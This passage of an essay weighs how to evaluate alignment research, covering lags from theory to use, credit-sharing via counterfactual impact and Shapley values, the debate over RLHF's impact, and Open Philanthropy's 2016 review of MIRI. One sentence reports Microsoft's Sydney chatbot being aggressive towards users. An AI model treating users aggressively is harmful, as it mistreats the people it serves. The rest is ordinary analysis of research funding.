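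The choice of how far back to look also affects any count of alignment research. Someone investigating why one version of a chatbot was safer than the last would mostly find the work of engineers and experimenters, while someone investigating how it became possible to train a chatbot at all could go back through decades of statistics and learning theory. The 2025 Shallow Review covers twelve months, a far shorter period than even Hindsight covered.

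### How long results usually take

In Project Hindsight, directed basic research took a median of nine years to reach the design of a weapon, and some undirected research took 20 years or more. These figures cover only research that someone eventually used, so they don't show how many projects succeeded.

The directed research often sought to explain technology that worked fairly well but that engineers did not understand in detail. For example, engineers had difficulty extracting information from radar signals, which led to research on filter theory and then to much better radars. Noisy propellers led to theoretical work on cavitation, the formation of bubbles in fast-moving water, and then to quieter torpedoes. Developers of language models are in a similar position today, which suggests that theory may be useful soonest where it explains the failures of methods they already use.

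It is hard to say which of the two lags is the fairer standard for agent foundations. MIRI turned to formal mathematics in 2013, so the agenda is about 13 years old, past the median for directed research but short of 20 years. Its researchers have always had a practical purpose, which makes the work sound directed, and Hindsight linked the shorter lag to researchers' motivation to see their work applied. But directed research in Hindsight also had engineers who had described their problem and were ready to use the answer, and Hindsight gave this as a reason the research was used so often. For most of those 13 years, agent foundations had no such engineers, because the agents it studies did not exist.

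Medicine has better data on lags, but the data are weaker than the often-quoted figure of 17 years for research to reach patients suggests. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers that had measured such lags and found few of them comparable, because researchers had measured different things between different points. They concluded that the existing figures were of limited use to anyone managing research.

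A donor needs to know how often research produces results and how long that takes. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites a finding by Contopoulos-Ioannidis that only 25% of high-impact basic-science articles that clearly promised a treatment or a means of prevention had led to a clinical trial after 20 years. Contopoulos-Ioannidis also found that when a discovery did lead to a highly cited study in humans, the first one came a median of 24 years later. The 25% figure covers only articles that already looked promising, so the rate for basic research in general must be lower.

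Some papers get no attention for decades and then turn out to be important. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for them among 22 million papers. They drew a straight line on a graph from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, then measured how far the paper fell below the line in between:

score = Σₜ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

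Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t, ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs up to the best year. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores zero. One that gets no citations for ten years and then 20 in the next scores 90, because the line rises by two citations a year and the gaps are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18.

The scores showed no natural break between ordinary papers and neglected ones. Many papers became influential more than 50 years after publication, often in a different discipline. The most extreme cases were more common in some fields, including mathematics. Ke and colleagues saw this as evidence against judging research by its early citations.

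However, *Forsaking your own* (2025) reports that Glänzel and others analysed about half a million papers from 1980 and concluded that nearly all significant research was well cited within three to five years.

The two findings are compatible. In Ke and colleagues' data, the vast majority of papers had low scores, and nearly 90% had already passed their peak and fallen sharply. But among 22 million papers, even a rare pattern produces many examples. A theorist can truthfully say that some great work was ignored at first, but ignored papers hardly ever become important, which matters more to a donor judging one of them. Even a well-cited theorem may still be far from any practical use.

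### Methods that stop counting as safety research

An agenda can also disappear from the record because it succeeded. In the 2026 genealogy's keyword search, the number of papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, a 71-fold increase, while safety papers as a whole rose elevenfold. Yet the same compiler's list of events has no entry after 2017 for reward modelling, the part of the method in which a model learns to predict people's ratings.

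Companies had made the method part of ordinary training, and people stopped thinking of it as safety research. A reader relying on the list of events would conclude that work on reward modelling ended just as the method was about to spread, while one relying on the keyword count would credit alignment research with hundreds of papers by people who may only have wanted to make chatbots more helpful. Neither the list nor the count measures the benefit or shows who deserves credit for it.

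A theory's influence can be missing from citations entirely, because engineers who use Ohm's law do not cite Ohm. Hindsight describes several such contributions that its events could not capture. Among the people behind the events whose backgrounds were known, more than nine in ten held degrees in science or engineering, and the report describes this training as a major benefit of undirected research. Scientists had also built precise instruments for their own purposes that engineers later used, and had supplied the contents of the handbooks that engineers consulted.

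Failed projects also contributed. The Navaho missile never entered service, but it produced a lot of technology that other weapons used. A count of successful missiles would leave out that contribution.

Direct contributions are better documented than indirect ones. The team that studied the Minuteman II missile reported that companies were happy to supply evidence of their work, while government laboratories often lacked the time, the old files or the motive to document their "remote and indirect contribution". Alignment has a similar imbalance, because a company that trains a model has good reason to describe its safety methods, but nobody is paid to trace those methods back to the old forum posts that may have inspired them.

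Eugene Garfield's 1980 paper on delayed recognition was itself recognized late and through someone else's work. According to *Forsaking your own*, other researchers paid it little attention until 2004, when Anthony van Raan named such papers "Sleeping Beauties" and the subject became fashionable. Of the 187 papers that have cited Garfield's paper since then, 141 also cite van Raan, so most of its later readers probably found it through van Raan's better name for the idea.

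Researchers can partly measure how indirect a result's influence is by counting cit​ation steps. For example, *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* describes finding the shortest chain of citations from a laboratory paper to an article about humans. In alignment, the chain could run from a theorem to a paper about a deployed model. A theorem with no such chain has probably had little influence through the published literature. But a chain is only weak evidence of influence, because a single citation made out of courtesy can complete it.

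### A model of two agendas

Two invented agendas illustrate how delay affects a comparison. Agenda A produces methods for current models. It yields 10 units of value in its first year, and its yield halves each year after that because its methods stop working as models change. Its total approaches 20. Agenda B produces nothing for nine years and has a 30% chance of yielding 100 units in the tenth.

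The last row of the table adds a deadline. Results are worth nothing if they come after the critical period, when AI systems become so capable that alignment methods have to work.

| How someone judges the agendas | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| At year five, by results so far | 19.4 | 0 |
| At year ten, with no deadline | 20 | 30 |
| At year ten, with an even chance that the critical period comes first | at most 20 | 15 |

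The 30 and 15 are expected values, which nobody would observe. A judge who looked at B's record in year ten would see either 100 units or, seven times out of ten, none, even though B had been the better bet with no deadline.

B's expected value is

100 × p × s

where p is the chance that the research succeeds and s is the chance that the critical period has not come by year ten. With no deadline, B beats A if p is more than 20%. With an even chance of running out of time, p has to be more than about 40%. Two people who agree completely about the quality of B's research can therefore disagree about funding it, because they expect powerful AI at different times.

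How quickly A's methods go out of date matters just as much. If they kept 70% of their value each year instead of 50%, A would produce about 32 units in ten years and beat B even without a deadline. Some empirical work may lose value more slowly than 50% a year, since developers have been using RLHF for years on models far larger than those it started with. A trick that stops one kind of attack on one model may lose value faster.

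The model also adds up value from different years, as if a safer chatbot in year one were as good as a safer superintelligence in year ten. Some people care mostly about the critical period. If that period came in year ten, A would be producing only 0.02 units a year, and B's 30% chance would be worth far more. If it came in year three, A would be producing 2.5 units and B would be producing nothing.

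### Whether "later" can excuse anything

The main objection to arguments like these is that they protect any research agenda from criticism. A theorist with no results after five years can promise them within ten, and if none have come by then, can point to the paper by the statistician Karl Pearson that, in Ke and colleagues' data, was rarely cited for more than a century. Experimenters can do the same, and those who hope to reverse-engineer neural networks completely are also asking for time.

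Funders sometimes give up too early. Hindsight describes cases where experts disagreed sharply about an approach, and the person who believed in it had to leave the group and find new funding. In at least four of these cases the idea became a dominant technology, and Hindsight concludes that enforcing reasonable cost-effectiveness criteria would probably have ended work on it. But Hindsight covers only successes, and nobody knows how many other researchers left their colleagues, found new funding and were wrong.

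The better reply is that an agenda can have intermediate milestones, and people can forecast those. Suppose that B has to pass three:

- By year three, its researchers find a definition that handles a published list of difficult cases. The chance of this is 80%.
- If they do, there is a 75% chance that by year six they prove a theorem about it under assumptions a real system could meet.
- If they prove the theorem, there is a 50% chance that by year ten someone turns it into a working method.

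Multiplying the three probabilities gives the original 30%, but a judge at year five no longer has to score B as zero. If B has passed the first milestone, its chance of success has risen to 37.5%, and passing the second would raise it to 50%. If B has missed the first, its chance is close to zero and the donor can stop paying. If B's backers would be just as hopeful after a miss, passing the milestone shouldn't raise anyone's confidence in B.

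People have made forecasts about theoretical work. One from 2016 was about agent foundations and deep learning, and Christiano expected that ARC might learn within a year that its bet was bad. Such forecasts are most useful when someone outside the agenda makes them too, because a theorist who sets the milestones alone has a reason to choose easy ones.

Milestones also have drawbacks. Researchers may keep working towards a theorem they no longer believe in because they promised it to a funder. A good theorist may also discover in year two that the original question was confused, which is progress but looks like a missed milestone. A funder could allow for this by letting researchers replace a milestone if they publish their reasons and a new forecast before the original deadline.

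### AI-assisted proofs and the pace of theory

The assumption that B's lag stays at ten years is becoming doubtful, because in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. If much of the lag in alignment theory comes from the difficulty of proving things, that lag could soon become much shorter.

Lags can shrink quickly when people have enough reason to shorten them. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* considers how medicine's 17-year lag between research and use could fall to 17 months in a pandemic. But the vaccine developers knew exactly what they were trying to make and could draw on many years of earlier research, while alignment theorists are often still deciding what to prove.

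Let f be the fraction of the lag that researchers spend on proofs, and suppose that AI makes this part k times faster and leaves the rest alone. The new lag is

old lag × (1 − f + f/k)

The next table uses a lag of ten years and proofs that are ten times faster. The assumed chance that the critical period begins is the same each year until it does, and reaches 50% within ten years. In the last column, it reaches 50% within five years, because the progress that helps theorists also makes AI systems more powerful.

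| Share of the lag spent on proofs | New lag | B's expected value | B's value if the critical period also comes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2 years | 17 | 10 |
| 50% | 5.5 years | 20 | 14 |
| 80% | 2.8 years | 25 | 20 |

Without help from AI, B was worth 15. With it, theorists end up better off only if proofs take up more than half of the lag. Otherwise they end up worse off despite working faster, because the deadline moves closer more quickly than their results do. AI also writes code and runs experiments, which would speed up A too, so a shorter lag for B does not by itself improve B's position relative to A.

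Nobody seems to have measured f for alignment theory. The history of AI debate offers one case, with mixed evidence. The prover-estimator theorem came five years after Barnes and Christiano described the problem it addresses, and correcting it took about another year. Some of that delay came from proofs. If the team had written the proof in a form that a computer could check, the computer would have rejected it, and AI systems can now do much of that writing.

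But Barnes objected that the protocol rejects some good arguments, which is not a flaw in the proof. A computer can check that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe what people were worried about. If choosing the problem was the slow part, AI would have produced the same theorem sooner, and the same objection would still apply.

Faster proofs could still help with choosing the problem. A theorist who can work out what a definition implies in an afternoon instead of three months can try far more definitions and discard most of them. An AI system may also find a counterexample that shows a definition is bad before anyone builds on it. If so, the split between proving and choosing is too simple, and the table understates how much AI could help.

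A rapid increase in the number of theorems could also make the choice harder. If proofs become very easy to produce, the number of theorems will be an even worse measure of an agenda's progress than it is now, and someone will have to read them to find out which ones matter. A milestone such as "prove a theorem about this definition" would lose most of its value as evidence, so funders would need to ask for something that stays difficult, such as a definition that experimenters agree captures the failure they see in real models.

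Hindsight found that more than 85% of its technological events came after a group working on the application had defined the problem. For alignment theory, that group would be the people who train and test models. If alignment theory resembles weapons research in this respect, theorists could shorten the lag by spending more time with that group, whether or not a machine does the proofs.

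## Dividing credit between theorists and experimenters

If theorists work more closely with the people who train models, more of the field's results will be joint. For example, a theorist might define a kind of failure, and an experimental team might build a detector for it. Anyone comparing theoretical and empirical agendas then has to decide how much of the detector's value to credit to each.

The usual starting point is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes it as

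counterfactual impact = value of the world with the contributor − value of the world without them

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a given contributor, and in research someone else would often have made the same discovery a little later.

### Bringing results forward

Carl Scheele discovered oxygen in 1772, and Joseph Priestley discovered it independently in 1774. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* uses this case to show that a discovery can be hugely important while the value of one person having made it is fairly low, here because Priestley made the same discovery only two years after Scheele. A commenter there adds that Priestley's work was not wasted, since two groups who understand a result well are more likely than one to reach the next result.

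John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *Leading the parade* (2024) that we should ask how much later a discovery would have come without its discoverer. Newton probably sped up the discovery of calculus very little, because Leibniz developed it around the same time. Claude Shannon may have brought information theory forward by decades, because two engineers had laid the foundations about 20 years earlier and nobody else had built much on them since. Some readers disagree about both cases. One doubts that more than about five people alive in Newton's time could have invented calculus, and thinks Alan Turing was already close to some of Shannon's ideas.

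It would help to know how often researchers duplicate each other's discoveries. (Roughly) Daily (2025) gives Matt Clancy's tentative estimates: about 2–3% for simultaneous scientific discoveries, and perhaps an 8% chance that someone will reinvent a given invention within ten years. Independent discovery is more common for ideas already known to be big, according to Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*

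These low rates don't show that most researchers are irreplaceable, because people usually stop working on a problem once someone else has published the answer. John Hedley Brooke recounts in the *London Review of Books* that the sociologist Robert Merton argued that most discoveries with a single discoverer were also being pursued by other people, who stopped when the first person published.

### A worked example

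Suppose the detector is worth 10 units a year and will stay useful for the next ten years. With the theorist's definition, the team can build it immediately, so together they produce 100 units. Without the definition, the team needs six years to work out what to look for, which leaves four years of use and 40 units. The theorist alone builds nothing and produces 0 units.

The theorist's counterfactual impact is 100 − 40 = 60, all of it from having the detector six years sooner. The team's is 100 − 0 = 100. These add up to 160, more than the detector's value of 100, because 60 of the units required both contributors and each gets full credit for them.

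The theorist's share also depends on how long the detector matters. If it stayed useful for 20 years, the theorist would still have added 60 units, but out of a total of 200. If only the first five years counted because powerful AI arrived at the end of them, the team alone would have finished the detector too late, so the theorist would have added all of its value.

The Shapley value avoids the double counting. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Shapley values* loosely describes it as an average of a contributor's counterfactual impacts over the different ways the group could have come together. For n contributors,

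Shapley value = (1/n!) × Σ (value once the contributor joins − value just before)

where the sum runs over all n! orders in which they could have joined. Here there are only two orders:

| Order of joining | Theorist adds | Team adds |
|---|---|---|
| Theorist, then team | 0 | 100 |
| Team, then theorist | 60 | 40 |
| Average | 30 | 70 |

A rival team might also be able to do exactly the same work, with or without the theorist. If either team disappeared, the other would build the detector just as quickly, so each team's counterfactual impact would fall to 0. The theorist's would still be 60, so the total would be 60, less than the detector is worth.

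The Shapley values still add up to 100. The theorist adds nothing when joining first, which happens in a third of the orders, and 60 units otherwise, for an average of 40. The two teams share the other 60 equally.

Suppose the theorist costs $2 million and each team costs $4 million. The figures in brackets are the resulting yields, in units per $1 million.

| Rule | Theorist | Team | Rival team |
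|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact, one team | 60 (30) | 100 (25) | – |
| Shapley value, one team | 30 (15) | 70 (17.5) | – |
| Counterfactual impact, two teams | 60 (30) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Shapley value, two teams | 40 (20) | 30 (7.5) | 30 (7.5) |

With one team, counterfactual impact gives the theorist the higher yield, while Shapley value gives the team the higher yield. Two evaluators could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether theory or experiment had been more productive.

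### When to use each rule

Sempere prefers the Shapley value because people who each maximise their own counterfactual impact can do less good together. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund project P, which needs $2,000 and produces 15 units, or each fund a separate project that produces 10. If both give to P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, so P looks better to each of them, even though the separate projects would produce 20 in total. The Shapley value of giving to P is 7.5 each, so if they maximised that instead, they would choose the separate projects.

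But suppose Bob has already paid and cannot get the money back. Alice can now add 15 units by completing P or 10 by funding something else, so she should complete P, even though half the credit for it is only 7.5. A defender of the Shapley value can answer that Bob's payment is now fixed, so only Alice still has a choice. Her Shapley value then equals her counterfactual impact.

*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) argues more generally against dividing up the total, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Four people can save a hundred lives if they all join a rescue, and nobody else can help. One of them could instead save fifty people elsewhere, but then the hundred would die. Equal sharing credits each rescuer with only 25 lives, so a rescuer trying to maximize their credit would wrongly leave to save the fifty. The essay criticizes equal sharing, but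 the Shapley value gives the same result here because the rescue needs all four people. One reader responds that dividing credit and choosing what to do are different tasks.

A donor who is deciding whether to pay the theorist, and knows that the team is already funded, should use the counterfactual figure of 60. Two donors publishing the results of past grants should use the Shapley value instead, because its shares add up to the detector's 100 units. If they used counterfactual figures, they would claim 60 and 100 units for the same detector.

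Counterfactual impact is also the right rule for deciding whether to hire a second team. In this example, a donor who already funds one team gains nothing from its rival, which matches the rival's counterfactual impact of 0 but not its Shapley value of 30. The donor might still pay for the rival as insurance if the first team could fail, but that would change the example.

### Guesses about worlds that did not happen

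Both rules depend on facts that nobody has. The figure of 40 for the team working alone is a guess about what would have happened if the theorist had done something else. If the true figure were 80, the theorist's counterfactual impact would be 20 instead of 60. If it were 10, the impact would be 90. In each case, the theorist's Shapley value would be half the counterfactual impact.

The Shapley value usually requires many more guesses. One theorist and two teams can form seven different groups, and only the full group existed, so an evaluator has to guess what the other six would have done. With ten contributors, there are 1,022 such groups. Computers can estimate the Shapley value from a sample of groups, but the evaluator still has to supply a value for each one sampled.

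An evaluator also has to decide whether to count a team as one contributor or several. Suppose the experimental team has nine people and can't build anything if one of them is missing. If each person counts separately, the theorist adds value only by joining last, which happens in a tenth of the possible orders, so the theorist's Shapley value falls from 30 to 6. The theorist's counterfactual impact is still 60. Some experimental papers have far more authors than a typical theoretical forum post, so counting each author separately could move a lot of credit from theory to experiment.

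Sempere illustrates a similar problem with a hypothetical vaccination campaign. A charity spends $100,000 on reminders that lead to 500,000 additional vaccinations. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets credit for 250,000 of them, at $0.40 each. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for only about 45,000, at $2.20 each.

Weighting every order equally is also a choice, and a commenter under *Leading the parade* calls it arbitrary. If the evaluator gives weight w to the order in which the team joins first, the theorist's credit is 60w, which is the usual 30 when w is one half. Using the historical order would give no credit to a theorist who wrote down the definition before the team began. That seems wrong, but no experiment could show that one half is right.

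Some evidence can improve guesses about what would have happened without a particular contribution. INSEAD Knowledge describes a way to find recent simultaneous discoveries automatically, so that researchers can compare what happened to the same idea in different places. But such pairs exist only for ideas that two groups reached, so they are a poor guide to ideas that only one person would have had. A UK government report on research evaluation concludes that there is no "methodological silver bullet" for finding out what would have happened without a programme.

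### The dispute over the 2020 database

Riedel and Deibel had to make this kind of guess for their 2020 database. They excluded papers that researchers would probably have written even if nobody worried about the safety of transformative AI. They did this because there were far too many papers merely relevant to safety to include them all, and because they wanted to support people working on the problem deliberately.

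Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, objected in the comments that the database included a 2019 robustness paper with co-authors at DeepMind but omitted another from the same year with the same first author and four times as many citations. It also left out influential papers on verification, or proving that no small change to a network's input will change its answer. Steinhardt acknowledged that he was biased because he had worked with some of the researchers.

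Riedel replied that the tilt was towards safety organisations, including small ones, because the compilers had asked those organisations for lists of papers. Riedel added the papers Steinhardt had named but expected to drop them at the next review, and said many of DeepMind's similar papers should probably be dropped too.

Steinhardt agreed that similar papers would probably have appeared within three years anyway, but thought it unreasonable to require researchers to be harder to replace than that. Steinhardt also thought most of the included papers from DeepMind and CHAI would fail the same test. Judging papers by motivation could also favour organisations with a safety brand, since a compiler may infer the motivation from the brand.

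Steinhardt illustrated the problem by imagining that a small group at MIRI had worked on verification and received little attention from other academics. Its papers would probably have qualified for inclusion. In reality, two early papers by academics led many others to work on verification. This seems strictly better for safety, but it made the work look like ordinary machine learning. Riedel replied that the imaginary MIRI papers should not have qualified either, but admitted that a non-expert might have included them because MIRI would have explained the connection to transformative AI. Riedel was open to including important early papers with a less direct connection, but lacked the expertise to identify them.

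Part of the disagreement comes from combining two questions: whether a paper would exist if nobody worried about transformative AI, and how soon someone else would have written it. If ten safety groups are racing to prove the same theorem, the winner's paper exists because of safety concerns but is easy to replace. A paper by someone who has never heard of AI risk could be much harder to replace.

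A yes-or-no rule also gives no credit for speed. If a verification method is worth 10 units a year, getting it three years early adds 30 units, but a database that credits only work that would never otherwise have appeared records zero. The rule probably favours agent foundations over robustness, because companies and universities already have reasons to make networks robust, but few have reason to study self-modifying agents. Citation counts probably favour robustness.

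### Credit for learning from human feedback

RLHF is a harder case, because theorists and experimenters can both claim credit for it and some people think it did more harm than good. Christiano describes its history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He first wrote about the approach in 2015 and began full-time work at OpenAI in 2017. He considered starting with feedback generated by an algorithm, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that human feedback would be more convincing. Geoffrey Irving joined the same year and later built a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Irving and Christiano saw the method as a step towards more ambitious ones such as debate.

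#### How much earlier it came

Christiano is sure that someone would eventually have developed RLHF. He thinks the most likely person was John Schulman, whose team he believes built ChatGPT. Schulman moved to language models after GPT-3 succeeded in 2020, and Christiano thinks he would have used RLHF or something equally good. ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Christiano does not estimate how far the 2019 project brought RLHF forward, but these dates suggest perhaps one to four years.

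Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, is less convinced that others would have developed RLHF. He points out that the only other company focused on AI capabilities that had built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which had many of the same people. A team with no connection to Christiano's would have been better evidence. Schulman was also partly motivated by safety, so Habryka doesn't count him as an independent inventor.

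An early start is useful only if researchers can do something with the extra time. Christiano says most follow-up methods did not work well on GPT-3 and started working only later. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with much smaller models, but was wrong by a factor of about 100. He considers this the best argument that the work had little impact, because alignment researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods suited to small models.

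#### What would have replaced it

The most likely substitute was supervised training, in which a model imitates examples of good answers. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it that way. He points to two OpenAI models from 2022, an earlier one trained to imitate outputs that reviewers had rated highly and a later one trained with full RLHF. In the comparisons he had seen, the later model was only modestly better. Habryka expects that good examples would have been much harder to produce and would have given developers less control, for instance over whether a chatbot said something controversial.

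In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that could be aggressive towards users. Another writer guessed that Microsoft had not used RLHF, and Habryka, relying on that guess, took Sydney's behaviour as evidence that the best substitute for RLHF produced an unsellable product. Another commenter blamed poor training, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

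Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF. OpenAI's two models may have learned from different data, and Sydney could search the web, which gave users new ways to provoke it. The earlier OpenAI model is also an odd example of a model trained without RLHF, since it too learned from human ratings, and some people would call its training a form of RLHF. Defining RLHF narrowly enough to exclude that training makes it look easy to replace, because the nearest substitute is so similar.

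#### Faster AI progress as a cost

Habryka mainly objects that RLHF made AI more profitable. He estimates that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, mostly because of RLHF. If that investment brings dangerous AI closer, it should be subtracted in the calculation.

Christiano answers that ChatGPT surprised people because they had underestimated language models, and that they would have realised this by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He would rather ask how many dollars of investment moved forward in time, and how far. He also objects that if every event of this size had such a large effect, the total would far exceed the actual variation in AI investment.

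He later pointed out a flaw in that objection. When causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up, rather than the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Habryka's figure was therefore possible, though not necessarily right.

Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have arrived 1–4 weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, and Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. Christiano also guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. That guess is not comparable with the ChatGPT estimates, because ChatGPT also depended on a better underlying model and a free, convenient interface. Still, the estimates show how a method could arrive years early but speed up AI as a whole by only days or weeks, because it was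 one of many contributions and had close substitutes.

Another critic in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, alignment researchers' work on it was at best neutral. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and differently matters, and that this is the main effect of most science and engineering.

The discount for replaceability has to apply to benefits and harms alike. If a method arrives t years early and does b units of good and h units of harm in each of those years, its net counterfactual impact is

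t × (b − h)

Reducing t brings the result closer to zero but cannot turn a harmful method into a good one. Someone who says that RLHF did little harm because others would soon have developed it must also accept that it did little good, unless the benefits and harms came at different times. Christiano argues that they did, because alignment researchers could start on harder problems in the early years, when the method mattered less to companies, and by the time it mattered commercially others would have been ready to build it. The failure of the follow-up work on GPT-3 weakens this defence because it reduces the benefit of those early years.

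An early start can be harmful. Suppose the detector also makes AI more profitable, which does 70 units of harm over the first six years, when the world is unprepared, and 10 over the last four. The theorist and the team together now produce 100 − 80 = 20 units, while the team alone would have produced 40 − 10 = 30. The theorist's counterfactual impact is −10 and their Shapley value is −5, even though the detector does more good than harm overall. The team's Shapley value is 25.

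Counterfactual impact can also leave nobody responsible for a harm. In another of Sempere's examples, ten people each release a copy of a harmful AI model, and the first release does all the damage, worth 10 million units. If any one of them had held back, the others would still have caused the same damage, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. The Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of the damage.

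### People who do both kinds of work

The worked example's division between a theorist and separate experimenters does not fit RLHF. According to a podcast interview (Filan, 2021), Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, then did alignment research at OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team. He left at the start of 2021 to return to theory. Irving worked on both the theory of debate and the first RLHF project on language models. Brown-Cohen proved theorems about debate and contributed to the Google DeepMind experiment that used debate to train a model.

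Suppose one person does the work of both the theorist and the first team, while the rival team remains separate. This person can produce 100 units alone, and the rival can produce 40. The person adds 100 units when joining first and 60 when joining second, so their Shapley value is the average, 80. When two contributors did the same work, their Shapley values were 40 and 30, or 70 together. The combined credit rises from 70 to 80 even though the detector and the amount of work are the same.

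It is also unclear which agenda should get the 80 units. An evaluator could divide them by time spent, but a theorist who has one good idea in a month and then spends three years building it would get almost no credit for the idea. Dividing them by what each role added would require knowing how well Christiano would have done as an experimenter without what he knew from his theoretical work, and he may not know that either.

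Experience in either theory or experiments can help with the other. Christiano argues that putting theoretical ideas into practice builds skills that inform later alignment research and make it easier to implement. If he is right, some of the value of his years at OpenAI may appear in ARC's theoretical work, while the cost of those years is counted under experiments. A tally that sorts people by their current job would count both the cost and the value of his whole career under theory.

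### Why replaceable work is easier to see

If twenty groups are close to the same result, the first to publish has nineteen other groups of informed readers who can check its paper, cite it and build on it. The paper will look important, even though it may have brought the result forward by only a few months. A theorist working alone on an unusual problem has no such audience. Large empirical agendas therefore have an advantage in any count of citations or follow-up papers, and some of that advantage comes from their researchers being easy to replace.

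In *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* (2024), Wentworth looks for discoveries that nobody else was close to making, and complains that there seemed to be no list of them. A commenter there notes that when a discovery has only one discoverer, it is hard to verify that nobody else was close to making it, unless people then neglected it for a long time. Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity were neglected in this way, but several scientists rediscovered them decades later, so even Mendel may have changed little.

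Work can also be irreplaceable because few other people thought it worth doing. If nobody else would have proved a theorem for another 30 years, its author may have seen something that everyone else missed, or other mathematicians may have considered the problem and sensibly chosen a better one. If the theorem is worth 0.1 units a year, proving it 30 years early adds 3 units. That is less than the 5 units added by a popular method that is worth 10 units a year and arrives six months early. If the theorem is worth 1 unit a year, it adds 30 units. The number of people working on agent foundations helps us estimate how much later its theorems would otherwise have been proved, but we can infer little from it about how much they are worth each year.

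## Expert review in place of counting: the 2016 assessment of MIRI

A donor can judge the value of a theorem by asking people who understand it. Open Philanthropy tried this in 2016, when it was considering a grant to MIRI, and published what is probably the most thorough assessment of any theoretical alignment agenda. Reviewing the work was hard because few people were clearly qualified to judge it. MIRI worked outside universities, on problems that often belonged to no academic subfield.

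### How the review worked

MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that would take too long to check. The fifth was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself.

According to Open Philanthropy, two of its four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the first four papers. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, so it presented the result in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's officer for AI risk grants. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. Staff and advisers then met for a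 day to compare impressions.

They concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations. Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers thought the five results together were comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and that a supervised student would have been substantially more productive.

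Open Philanthropy also thought the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund. It was less sure of this, and some advisers thought a version of the agenda could be very valuable if MIRI pursued it well.

Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and instead gave $500,000 for one year. It made this grant partly because of MIRI's early work on the value alignment problem, which MIRI had been writing about in depth since 2001, when hardly anyone else was. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that this work deserved some support, so one of the outputs they valued most was MIRI's statement of the problem, which was not among the five results.

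### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains most of the individual verdicts. The paper the reviewers liked best was about software that checks mathematical proofs. Suppose a program will install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version will do the same with its successor, so the first program has to reason about a proof checker that reasons about another proof checker. A powerful logical system cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's theorems, but the paper showed how to build a tower of such checkers of any height by making stronger mathematical assumptions for each extra level.

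The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The two advisers who read it disagreed about its relevance. One thought it about as promising as other safety research, while the other thought it less promising, mainly because future AI systems would probably rely on rules of thumb rather than proofs.

Another paper was about predicting the results of computations when the answers arrive after longer and longer delays. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to replicate them, and perhaps a month or two to write a correct proof. The first reviewer knew of no other work on unbounded delays, while the second listed many related papers and said at least two already allowed for such delays.

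Two qualified people gave estimates for the same paper, in graduate-student time, that ranged from a day to about two months. Neither was impressed by the paper, so the disagreement hardly affected the verdict, but it suggests that graduate-student time is a very imprecise unit.

### Dividing the output by the budget

MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015 and expected to spend $1.8–2 million in 2016, so 18 months cost it roughly $2.6 million. Dividing that by one to three years of a student's work gives $0.9–2.6 million per student-year, which would be a terrible price.

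Dividing the budget by the five results is misleading because the budget also paid for operations, workshops, fundraising and other research. MIRI's researchers released ten papers related to its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016 alone. Open Philanthropy had also asked for a selection that favoured work by newer staff, partly to avoid conflicts of interest over older work that Christiano might have contributed to.

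The main reason for the weighting was that Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether another new researcher would be valuable. That depends on marginal yield, whereas dividing output by the whole budget gives an average. The larger grant would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers at $250,000–375,000 each per year, and a donor would need to compare that annual cost per researcher with what one new researcher produces. The reviewers estimated only the combined output of several people, so their figure doesn't give the marginal yield either.

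### MIRI's predictions and replies

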